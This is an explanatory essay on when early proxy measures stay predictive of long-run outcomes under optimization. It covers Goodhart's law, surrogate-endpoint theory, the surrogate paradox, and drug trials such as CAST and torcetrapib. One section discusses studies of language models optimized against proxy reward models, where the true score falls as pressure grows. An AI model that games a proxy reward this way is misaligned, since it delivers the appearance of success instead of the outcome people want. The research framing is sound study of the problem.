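# Short-Horizon Proxies That Stay Predictive of Distant Outcomes When Optimized

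## Three tests for an early signal: correlation, effect and optimization

A short-horizon *proxy* is an early measurement that people use in place of a *target outcome*, a result they care about but will not see for months or years. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) lists three familiar proxies. Researchers in AIDS trials track viral load and CD4 cell counts, because counting deaths takes years of follow-up. Economists use children's test scores as an early sign of how an early-childhood programme will affect adult earnings. Online advertisers optimize for clicks, although they want purchases.

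A proxy can become less predictive once somebody acts to raise it. The *optimizer* is whoever or whatever chooses those actions, such as a product team deciding which changes to ship, a learning algorithm, or a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly those choices favour high proxy values, compared with ordinary behaviour. Picking the better-scoring of two designs applies a little pressure, while trying ten thousand and keeping the top scorer applies a great deal. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) ties the size of the effect to the amount of power that goes into optimizing the proxy.

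Proposals for early signals that might stay predictive when optimized fall into four groups. The first measures a *mediator*, a variable through which the action affects the target outcome. The second combines several early signals into a single prediction. The third picks signals that are hard to change without improving the outcome itself. The fourth, *recalibration*, keeps re-estimating how the proxy relates to the outcome as real outcomes come in. People use "predictive" for three different properties, and whether any of these proposals works depends on which one is meant.

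### Three tests

A proxy passes the *correlation test* if cases with a high proxy value tend to have a good target outcome. It passes the *effect test* if an action's effect on the proxy predicts that action's effect on the target outcome. It passes the *optimization test* if the action available to the optimizer that raises the proxy most is also the best action for the target outcome, or close to it.

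The same example illustrates all three tests. In a class of past experiments, user activity at 7 days correlates with activity at 60 days. A team then tries to raise 7-day activity by sending a notification every seven days. A participant described this case at a 2026 industry workshop on long-run evaluation, and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) records it as "metric gaming". The participant's account includes no figures, so the ones below are invented.

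Suppose that 50% of the users who open an app on day 7 also open it on day 60, compared with 10% of other users. Day-7 activity easily passes the correlation test. These two rates also give a forecast of day-60 activity for any action. If 30% of users are active on day 7 after the action, the forecast is 0.5 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 22%.

| Action (all figures invented) | Active on day 7 | Day-60 activity, forecast | Day-60 activity, actual |
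|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| Simpler sign-up | 33% | 23.2% | 23% |
| Better recommendations | 36% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Notification every seven days | 55% | 32% | 19% |

The team has already run the sign-up and recommendation experiments, and the forecast was about right in both, so the proxy passes the effect test too. The team then searches for the action that raises day-7 activity most, and finds the notification. People tap it, glance at the app and leave. Notifications go out weekly from day 7 to day 63, so none arrives on day 60, and by then some users have deleted the app out of irritation. Of the four actions, the notification has the worst target outcome despite having the best proxy value.

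The team could not have learned this from its records. If the past experiments had included the notification, the proxy would have failed the effect test as well, but they included only what people had already tried. The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-run outcome from early signals, performs well only among experiments of the same class, and a search for the highest proxy value is not limited to that class.

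A small model from Xu and colleagues shows why correlation is weak evidence about effects. In the model, *A* is 1 for people who get a treatment and 0 for the rest, and *X* is a trait that half of them have. The proxy is *S* = *A* + α*X* plus noise, and the outcome is *Y* = −*A* + α*X* plus noise. The correlation between *S* and *Y* is then (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α is 10 and approaches 1 as α grows. Yet the treatment raises everyone's proxy by 1 and lowers everyone's outcome by 1. When α is large, the correlation comes almost entirely from differences between people, which are much larger than the treatment's effect on any of them. Similarly, keen users of the app are active on both days whatever the team does.

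That is a constructed case, and in practice the two properties may well go together. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) measured how closely they do at the online retailer Zalando, using 262 randomized experiments and 69 candidate proxies for profit. If a treatment group happens by chance to contain more big spenders, the proxy and profit both rise, so a proxy can seem to pass the effect test on treatments that did nothing. To avoid this, Provenzano split each experiment's customers into two random halves, took the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on profit from the other, and checked whether the two agreed across experiments. Proxies that correlated more strongly with profit among customers tended to rank higher on this agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

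So correlation is a usable first screen, at least on that archive, though with a rank correlation of 0.65 many candidates could still be misranked. The target was also not very distant (profit during the experiment plus four weeks), and only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects was real. The rest was sampling error. Other researchers had expected the opposite pattern. In the standard example, users who click more also tend to buy more, but a clickbait treatment raises clicks and lowers purchases. Provenzano also points out that neither kind of agreement shows that changing the proxy would change the outcome.

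A proxy can also fail to identify the best action when every effect on it agrees in direction with the effect on the outcome, even if no new action is introduced. Another example from Xu and colleagues, with simple numbers added, shows how. A treatment helps two equally large groups. In one group it raises the proxy by 3 and the outcome by 3, and in the other it raises the proxy by 5 but the outcome by only 1. Everyone gains on both measures, so with unlimited supplies, maximizing the proxy correctly leads to treating everyone. With supplies for only half the people, it leads to treating the second group, which raises the outcome by 1 per person treated. Choosing people at random would raise it by 2 on average, and treating the first group would raise it by 3.

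Xu and colleagues measure this shortfall as *surrogate regret*, which is the expected target outcome under the best rule minus the expected target outcome under the rule that is best for the proxy. In the example, the regret averaged over the whole population is 0 without the supply limit and 1 with it. A proxy that passes the optimization test has a regret at or near zero. The same proxy can pass or fail depending on which choices are open to the optimizer, so the test requires specifying those choices as well as the proxy.

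Whether a proxy stays predictive also depends on how strongly it is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact case with five possible outputs. For the three common ones, the proxy and the true reward nearly agree. The two rare ones, which turn up 3.5% and 0.5% of the time, have the highest proxy scores (0.92 and 1.00) but poor true rewards (0.40 and 0.10). Over ordinary outputs, the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.93. If several outputs are drawn and the one with the highest proxy score is kept, the expected true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the number of draws grows. Based on the listed probabilities, the peak is at eight draws, so a team that stopped there would have reported a success, even though the reward falls to about 0.29 by a hundred draws.

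### How optimization breaks a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four routes to failure, which often occur together:

- Selection on noise ("regressional"): the proxy is the target outcome plus some error, so the cases with the highest proxy values are partly the ones with the luckiest errors.
- Extreme values ("extremal"): strong selection leads into a region where nobody had observed the relationship between proxy and outcome, and where it no longer holds.
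- Missing causal links ("causal"): the optimizer moves the proxy by a path that does not lead to the outcome, like a teacher who simply changes the grades.
- Gaming ("adversarial"): other people with aims of their own learn which measure counts and act on the measure.

The weekly notification is mainly a case of a missing causal link. If the team's bonuses hang on day-7 activity, it is gaming too.

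These routes differ in how much they can harm the outcome. When the error is independent of the outcome and both are normally distributed, selection on noise shrinks the expected gain but never makes it negative. If error and outcome vary equally, the outcome rises half as much as the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) finds that the true score does fall under strong optimization, and concludes that either the noise breaks those assumptions or another route is at work. A true score that levels off may reflect only noise, but independent, normally distributed noise can't explain one that falls.

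Each of the four structures mainly addresses one route to failure. Mediators address missing causal links, because they are chosen so that the action's effect runs through them. Combining signals addresses selection on noise, because independent errors partly cancel, and it may also capture causal paths that a single signal misses. Signals that are hard to influence address gaming. Recalibration addresses extreme values, because once outcomes from the newly reached region are available, one can estimate the relationship there instead of assuming it.

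The pairing is loose. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* proposes similar remedies for noise (a more tightly correlated proxy) and for missing links (checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy). For extreme values, however, it recommends aiming for a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads into unfamiliar territory. It offers little against gaming beyond keeping the proxy secret, which Garrabrant expects to fail against a sufficiently intelligent adversary.

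### Grades of evidence

Evidence that a proxy holds up under optimization comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

1. *Optimized and checked against the real long-run outcome.* An optimizer pushed on the proxy, and somebody then waited and measured the target outcome.
2. *Optimized against a simulated or short-run truth.* The pressure was real, but a simulation, another model or an early result took the place of the distant outcome.
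3. *Tested for prediction only.* Researchers compared the proxy with later outcomes, and no optimizer pushed on it.
4. *Argued only.* The support is a proof, a thought experiment or an anecdote.

The notification case is supported only by argument, and Provenzano's comparison tests only prediction. To earn the top grade, a single study must both optimize the proxy and wait a long time to measure the outcome. Each of the two largest bodies of evidence includes only one of these.

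Experiments on reward models test proxies under optimization pressure. A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to raise that score. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and optimized against those proxies. One method, best-of-*n* selection, generated up to 60,000 answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest. They measured the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original distribution. For best-of-*n* selection it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score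 followed *d*(α − β*d*), rising to a peak at *d* = α/2β and then declining. Gao and colleagues report that equal KL does not mean equal pressure across methods, because reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step, produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* selection for a similar result.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimization pressure a given amount of training data can support. In its fitted law, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of human-style comparisons used to train the proxy. In both studies, the gold score is available as soon as an answer exists. They are therefore good evidence about optimization pressure, but they provide no evidence about outcomes that take weeks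 to appear, such as users growing tired of a product.

Long-run studies on online platforms mostly have the reverse problem. In a Netflix analysis of 200 randomized tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. This is reassuring about delay, at least over two months, but the analysis compared two readings of the same tests and did not search for the treatment with the highest two-week reading. The large early effects that an optimizer looks for are also the least likely to have a measured long-run result. According to the workshop participants, teams typically end routine experiments early when the effects are very large in either direction, so some early effects lie far outside the range that the long-run experiments cover.

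## When optimizing a causal mediator also optimizes the distant outcome

A blood-pressure pill prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, so blood pressure is a mediator of the pill's effect. Other variables predict strokes without being mediators. Grey hair is associated with strokes because age causes both, but dyeing hair wouldn't prevent strokes. Smoking causes strokes, but the pill doesn't change how much people smoke, so counting cigarettes can't measure the pill's effect. Smoking is a mediator, however, for a programme that helps people quit. Whether a variable is a mediator therefore depends on the action as well as the outcome.

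Mediators are appealing as proxies because somebody paid to lower blood pressure apparently has to do something that also prevents strokes, whereas somebody paid to reduce grey hair will buy dye, which doesn't. Statisticians have worked out what has to be true for this reasoning to hold.

### Prentice's criterion, surrogacy and comparability

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid *surrogate*, a proxy meant to show a treatment's effect on the target outcome. The treatment *A* and the outcome *Y* must be independent given the surrogate *S*, written *A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*. Blood pressure meets the criterion if, among patients with the same blood pressure, those on the drug and those on a placebo go on to have strokes at the same rate.

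Full mediation, where the treatment's whole effect runs through the surrogate, isn't quite enough to meet the criterion, as Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*. Suppose the pill lowers everyone's blood pressure reading by 10 points, and compare a treated and an untreated patient who both now measure 140. Without the pill, the treated patient would have measured 150. If whatever pushed that patient to 150 also damages the arteries in other ways, the treated patient is more likely to have a stroke, even though the pill works entirely through blood pressure. An analyst who checks for a leftover treatment effect among patients with equal readings would wrongly conclude that the pill does harm by some other path.

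Yang and colleagues wanted to choose actions for an outcome that they could not yet see. They had an experiment that recorded people's background characteristics *X*, the action each person received and the surrogates, and a historical dataset that recorded *X*, the surrogates and the long-term outcome. They make three assumptions:

- *Random assignment*: chance decides who gets which action (the odds may depend on *X*), and every kind of person has some chance of getting each action.
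- *Surrogacy*: *A* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X* in the experiment. Given the surrogates and background characteristics, the action tells nothing more about the outcome.
- *Comparability*: *Y* given *S* and *X* has the same distribution in the experiment as in the historical data. A given surrogate value means the same thing in both places.

Surrogacy is Prentice's criterion with background characteristics added. Comparability is a separate condition that an action can violate. Yang and colleagues give the example of a newspaper where only the most dedicated subscribers read certain kinds of article unprompted. If a promotion gets less committed subscribers to read them, the same reading habits no longer indicate the same loyalty. Comparability also fails if the newspaper changes its definition of having read an article.

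### Why the best policy is the same on both measures

A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to people according to their characteristics, and its value *V* is the average outcome if everyone is treated by that rule. From the historical data, one can calculate a predicted outcome *Ỹ* = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*], the average long-term outcome of past people with those surrogates and characteristics. Under the three assumptions, Yang and colleagues prove that a policy's value on *Ỹ* equals its true value. The reasoning goes like this:

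1. Take people with characteristics *x* who received action *a*. Because chance assigned it to them, their average outcome is what *a* would produce for everyone like them.
2. Sort these people by their surrogate values. By surrogacy, the average outcome at each value is the same whichever action they received.
3. By comparability, that average is also the one in the historical data, which is *Ỹ*.
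4. Average over the surrogate values again. For every action and every kind of person, the mean of *Ỹ* now equals the mean of *Y*. A policy's value is a weighted average of these means, so it is the same on both measures.

Because the two values agree for every policy, the same policy is best under both. In Xu and colleagues' terms, surrogate regret is zero, and it stays zero however hard the optimizer searches among policies. But the result covers only the actions in the experiment, and it assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, part of the winning policy's predicted value will be due to luck.

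The guarantee applies to the predicted outcome *Ỹ*, not to the raw mediator *S*. Maximizing *S* and maximizing *Ỹ* are equivalent if an extra point of *S* is worth the same to everyone at every level and the actions cost nothing. Otherwise, maximizing *S* directly may direct effort toward people for whom an extra point is worth little.

### Getting only the direction right

Surrogacy and comparability rarely hold exactly. Yang and colleagues expect comparability in particular to fail somewhat in practice, because one way to satisfy it is to infer the surrogate's causal effect correctly from observational data. Weaker assumptions are enough for an optimizer, however, because it only needs to know which action is best for each person, not how much better it is.

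Let τ(*x*) be the true difference in expected outcome between two actions for people with characteristics *x*, and let τ̃(*x*) be the difference in the predicted outcome. *Sign preservation* requires τ and τ̃ to have the same sign for every pair of actions and every *x*. Yang and colleagues show that it can replace both surrogacy and comparability if the aim is only to find the best policy. When it fails, the loss is

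∫ τ\*(*x*) · 1[the chosen action is not the best one] d*F*(*x*),

where τ\*(*x*) is how much better the truly best action is than the chosen one, the bracketed term is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they don't, and *F* is the distribution of characteristics. In words, add up what people lose by getting the wrong action, and count nothing for everyone else.

Suppose a newspaper uses a prediction to decide which subscribers should get a discount:

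| Subscribers (all figures invented) | Share | True effect on revenue | Predicted effect | Offered? | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to cancel | 50% | +$10 | +$4 | Yes | $0 |
| Occasional readers | 30% | −$2 | +$1 | Yes | $2 |
| Loyal readers | 20% | −$8 | −$3 | No | $0 |

The prediction for the first row is $6 too low, but this loses the newspaper no money because the prediction still has the right sign. The prediction for occasional readers is only $3 too high, but it shows a $1 gain when the newspaper actually loses $2 on each of them. Averaged over all subscribers, the discount brings in $4.40 instead of the $5 that was possible.

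Small errors are therefore harmless when few true effects lie near zero. Yang and colleagues expect this when a treatment clearly works for some groups and has a small cost for everyone else. They are less confident that it holds for discounts, which lose money on subscribers who would have stayed anyway, by amounts that vary with how long each one stays. Poor background data can also lead to average effects close to zero, because people who gain get grouped with people who lose. This is partly why they also tested their method in field experiments at *The Boston Globe*.

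Sign preservation is enough only if the optimizer can choose each person's action separately. In the example from Xu and colleagues with supplies for only half the people, every effect had the right sign, but optimizing the proxy still selected the wrong half. The same can happen if a firm has to use one simple rule for everybody, because it must then weigh gains in one group against losses in another, which depends on the sizes of the effects as well as their signs.

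### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, an action raises a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia named the paradox in 2007. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the standard case, a heart drug that reduced irregular heartbeats but increased cardiac deaths.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traces the paradox to three possible sources. The action may harm the outcome through a path that bypasses the surrogate. Something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, making their association misleading. Or the action may improve the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate affects the outcome mostly in others.

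The mismatch between people means the paradox can occur even when the surrogate has a real causal effect on the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) states that, on average, the treatment can help the surrogate and the surrogate can help the outcome, while the treatment harms the outcome. In an invented example, half the members of a health scheme are fit and half are frail. An extra hour of exercise a month improves a fit member's health by 1 point and a frail member's by 5. A competition leads fit members to exercise 3 hours more but discourages frail members, who exercise 1 hour less, so average exercise rises by 1 hour. Exercise is good for every member, and the competition affects health only through exercise. But fit members gain 3 points and frail members lose 5, so average health falls by 1 point.

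If the scheme had recorded who was frail, a separate prediction for each group would have exposed the problem. This is one reason the definition of surrogacy includes background characteristics.

#### Conditions that rule it out

Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe a criterion that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2011. Plot the average outcome against the surrogate, with one curve for treated people and one for untreated people. The criterion has two parts:

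- At least one of the curves never falls as the surrogate rises.
- The treated curve is nowhere below the untreated curve.

The paradox is impossible if the treatment also shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, so that the share of people above any threshold is at least as large with treatment as without it. When the untreated curve never falls, for example, the effect of treatment can be split into two steps. Shifting the surrogate upwards along the untreated curve can't lower the average outcome, and neither can moving from there to the treated curve. In the exercise case, the distribution of hours doesn't shift upwards in this way among frail members, but you can't see this from average hours alone.

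The criterion allows direct effects as long as they don't leave treated people worse off than untreated people with the same surrogate value. Grey hair fails it because, among people with no visible grey, those who dye their hair are older on average and have more strokes, so the "treated" curve is lower.

Researchers can check conditions like these against data. The conditions in *Novel Criteria* involve only observed quantities, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sufficient and almost necessary, given what the data can reveal, for ruling out the paradox in averages. Hsiao and colleagues have developed statistical tests for another set of sufficient conditions. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) explains two problems with such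 tests. A surrogate can fail them even when no paradox occurs. More seriously, researchers can run them only in an old study that measured the outcome, while the decision concerns a new study that measured only the surrogate. Passing in the old study rules out the paradox in the new one only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome hasn't changed.

Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to change for the treatment effect to become negative. They take the curves from the old study, generate many altered versions within a set distance of them, and apply each version to the surrogate values from the new study. This gives a range of possible treatment effects on the unmeasured outcome. The surrogate is fragile if slightly altered curves produce many negative effects, and fairly safe if only very different curves do. They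 tried the method in simulations and on data from two HIV trials. For a single new treatment, this seems a sensible check. It is less reassuring under optimization, because the analyst chooses which kinds of change to consider, and an optimizer searching for high surrogate values may select the actions for which the relationship has changed most.

Protecting the average may also leave many individuals worse off. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. Prentice's criterion holds exactly, and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. Yet it turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5% of people, so it must do the reverse for 26.5%. Direct harms and direct benefits cancel out at each surrogate value, so the group averages don't reveal them. This matters for targeting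 policies because they pick out subgroups, and Ma and colleagues note that a surrogate that avoids the paradox on average in a whole population may still produce it in part of that population.

Nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, so the data fit many accounts of who gains and who loses. Liu and colleagues respond to this uncertainty by looking for the transformation of the surrogate that best predicts individual treatment effects under the least favourable of these accounts. When the data are compatible with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the transformation shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the surrogate. As a result, the method predicts less well when the surrogate was sound. It allows for populations with different characteristics, but it assumes that people with the same characteristics would respond as they did in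 the original trial, so it does not protect against errors caused by a new kind of treatment.

### A perfect surrogate and a new action

A two-action example shows how much depends on that last point. Let the outcome be the surrogate plus a direct effect, *Y* = *S* + *D*:

| Action (invented figures) | Change in surrogate | Direct effect | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
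| Action 2 | +3 | −4 | −1 |

The historical data include only people who received action 1 and people who received no action. In these data the surrogate is perfect. Every extra point of *S* comes with an extra point of *Y*, people with equal surrogates have equal outcomes whether or not they received action 1, and any test for a direct effect finds none. When action 2 becomes available, an optimizer that maximizes the surrogate chooses it for a predicted gain of 3. The outcome instead falls by 1, whereas action 1 would have raised it by 2.

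Raising the surrogate *S* by one point still raises the outcome by one point. Surrogacy holds when the only choices are action 1 and no action. It fails once action 2 is available, because people who received action 2 do 4 points worse than others with the same *S*. Sign preservation also fails, because action 2 scores 1 point higher on the surrogate but 3 points lower on the outcome. Randomly assigning action 2 would not help if the experimenters measured only the surrogate.

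A signal is therefore a valid surrogate only for a particular set of actions. The claim that blood pressure is "a valid surrogate for stroke" is incomplete unless it names the treatments. Optimization can undermine surrogacy because it tends to add actions to the set. A team that has exhausted its familiar options tries unfamiliar ones, or uses a familiar one at ten times the dose. If an optimizer only reassigns actions already in the data, the set stays the same and the proof from Yang and colleagues still applies.

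### How far mediators are safer than correlates

The case for preferring a mediator to a mere correlate rests on four debatable premises: the action works entirely through the mediator, nothing else confounds the relationship between mediator and outcome, this relationship holds when people try new actions, and it keeps its direction at extreme values.

**Full mediation.** Most actions have several effects. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a treatment that extends survival by improving a surrogate but can also kill through toxicity. If the toxic risk is unrelated to the surrogate, a bigger improvement in the surrogate still means a bigger benefit. But if the risk rises with the improvement, patients may gain nothing. Raising the dose to improve the surrogate further is an obvious way to cause this problem.

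But an optimizer doesn't need full mediation. In the two-action example, action 2 would still have been the better choice if its direct harm had been less than 1 point. More generally, suppose that *Y* = *S* + *D*, where the direct effect *D* of every available action is between −*b* and *b*. The action with the highest *S* then has a *Y* at most 2*b* below the best available, however many actions the optimizer searches. With a correlate, the shortfall has no such limit and grows with the apparent gain. Hair dye, for example, can remove all grey hair without preventing any strokes. The limit on the shortfall is probably the best argument for mediators, but it holds only if the direct effects of every available action are limited, including actions that nobody has tried.

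**The mediator and the outcome must not be confounded.** Randomly assigning an action does not randomize the mediator. People who read more of a newspaper may also stay subscribed longer because they like the newspaper, and then an estimate from historical data will be higher than the revenue an extra article actually adds. Suppose each extra weekly article is associated with $10 more revenue per subscriber, but persuading someone to read one more adds only $3. A promotion that costs $5 per subscriber and gets each to read one more article a week would appear to gain $5 per subscriber but would actually lose $2.

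Exaggerating a mediator's effect often leaves the ranking of options intact. If all the promotions cost the same, the one that produces the most extra reading is still the best, whether an article is worth $10 or $3. The error matters when the optimizer weighs the mediator against a cost or against doing nothing. A pure correlate is a worse target, because its true value is $0 and any money spent on raising it is wasted. If confounding is strong enough to reverse the apparent direction of the effect, the ranking would be wrong too, and historical data alone may not reveal this.

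**Stability over new actions.** The two-action example violates this premise, and success in one trial is weak evidence for it. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes surrogates that track the outcome across individuals from surrogates for which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across trials. A single trial can't show whether the second kind of agreement generalizes, so the paper pools results from several trials. It also recommends reporting a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new, similar trial would probably fall, because an average over past trials can look precise even when the trials differ a good deal.

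There is good reason to expect a causal mediator to be more stable than a mere correlate, because a causal mechanism should carry over to new actions where a correlation need not. If high blood pressure damages arteries, then lowering it ought to help whether the means is a pill, a diet or a device not yet invented. But this argument covers only the step from mediator to outcome, not the new device's other effects. It also requires the measurement to capture the actual cause. "Articles read" might count both an hour of absorbed reading and a click on a notification, and a new action could produce only clicks. Varied past actions help, and Yang and colleagues say that having similar interventions in the historical data makes comparability more credible. But a strong optimizer is likely to settle on an action that isn't similar, and neither their advice nor a prediction interval for similar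 trials covers that case.

**Direction at extreme values.** Lowering blood pressure prevents strokes up to a point, after which it causes fainting and more serious harm. An effect can reverse like this even with full mediation and no confounding, when the optimizer only does more of what was done before. Suppose the outcome is *Y* = *S* − *S*²/40 and all past values of *S* lie between 0 and 4. The curve is nearly straight over that range, so the data show no sign of a turn. The outcome peaks at *S* = 20, returns to zero at 40 and is negative beyond that, but an optimizer that extrapolates the straight line will keep raising *S*.

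The natural remedy, given in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, is to choose a high proxy value without going beyond familiar conditions. This is easier with a mediator than with a correlate, because knowledge of the mechanism may suggest where the benefit should stop, and researchers can test for that point directly in a trial of several doses. Without such knowledge, caution can sacrifice much of the achievable outcome. In this example, an optimizer that never exceeds the highest recorded value gets an outcome of 3.6, when 10 was available.

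## How mediators have fared in drug trials and language-model training

Drug developers optimize for mediators. A company that wants to prevent heart attacks can't wait years to learn how many each compound prevents, so its chemists make many compounds and keep the ones that most improve a surrogate such as cholesterol. They choose the dose in much the same way. Trials large enough to count deaths come only later. These trials show how a drug chosen for its effect on the surrogate affects the target outcome, which is the top grade of evidence.

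### Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These beats predict sudden death and could plausibly cause it. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that they can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood. Doctors therefore assumed the beats were a mediator and expected drugs that suppressed them to save lives.

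The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first looked for drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Its pilot study, begun in 1982, compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. Veeva's trial-registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, notes that the pilot was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected mortality. The main trial, CAST, then used the surrogate to select patients as well. According to the medical-study summary site 2 Minute Medicine, doctors first gave patients the drugs openly and kept those whose irregular beats fell by 80–90% on at least one drug. These patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

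Researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because they did so badly. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and new rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so they did not indicate that the drugs were causing more deaths.

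*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST; American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing mild irregular beats after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because CAST tested particular drugs, not suppression in general. Perhaps the extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs did harm in some other way. Or perhaps the beats cause deaths, and the drugs prevented some of these but caused more. CAST can't separate the two explanations, because everyone whose beats a drug suppressed was also exposed to its other effects. The difference matters for an optimizer, because a safer drug that suppresses the beats would save lives only if the second explanation is right.

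The choice of patients may also have contributed. Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that CAST enrolled people with only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia. When there is little risk to remove, even a small direct harm can outweigh the benefit. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and changed the protocol to attract patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias.

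A much smaller trial shows how a surrogate can improve because patients die. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a six-week comparison of another antiarrhythmic drug, lorcainide, with placebo. In week six, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for a recording had severe arrhythmias (8%), compared with 13 of 34 on placebo (38%). The investigators called lorcainide an effective antiarrhythmic agent. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. If the patients with the worst arrhythmias were the ones who died, the drug would have looked effective even if it had not suppressed any arrhythmias.

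### Cholesterol: LDL held, HDL did not

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). People with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer. Based on these correlations alone, lowering LDL cholesterol and raising HDL cholesterol both look like good targets.

Statins lower LDL cholesterol. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, published in 1994, 4,444 people with heart disease took either simvastatin or a placebo for a median of 5.4 years. Simvastatin lowered LDL by about 35%, and 182 of the people taking it died, compared with 256 on placebo.

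Pfizer developed torcetrapib mainly to raise HDL. The drug blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles, so it raises HDL and lowers LDL. The outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people with heart disease or diabetes. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* describes how all of them first took a statin at doses that brought their LDL below 100 mg/dL. Half then added torcetrapib. The drug did very well on the surrogates. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL rose by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL. But in December 2006 the trial's safety board counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2006), and Pfizer abandoned the drug. In the final analysis, torcetrapib raised the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 25% and the risk of death by 58%.

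Later drugs that block CETP help separate the possible causes. *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that dalcetrapib raised HDL without changing LDL, while anacetrapib changed both without the side effects seen with torcetrapib.

| Drug | Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Result of outcome trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin (a statin) | −35% | +8% | 30% lower risk of death |
| Dalcetrapib | None | +31% to +40% | No cardiovascular benefit |
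| Torcetrapib | −25% | +72% | 58% higher risk of death |
| Anacetrapib | −40% | +138% | 9% fewer major coronary events |

The lipid figures for anacetrapib come from an earlier trial than its outcome result. In the REVEAL trial of about 30,000 people, published in 2017, 10.8% of those on anacetrapib had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. Lower LDL could account for this modest gain. Some reviews, including *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond*, nonetheless count all these CETP inhibitors as failures.

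The dalcetrapib result suggests that raising HDL does little by itself. This explains why torcetrapib's huge effect on HDL brought no benefit, but it doesn't explain the extra deaths, especially as LDL fell by a quarter. Torcetrapib must have done harm in some other way. It raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. Yet *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), a summary by the American College of Cardiology, reports that patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality than those with smaller rises, and does not settle what caused the extra deaths. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the harm to effects unrelated to CETP more firmly than the trial's evidence supports.

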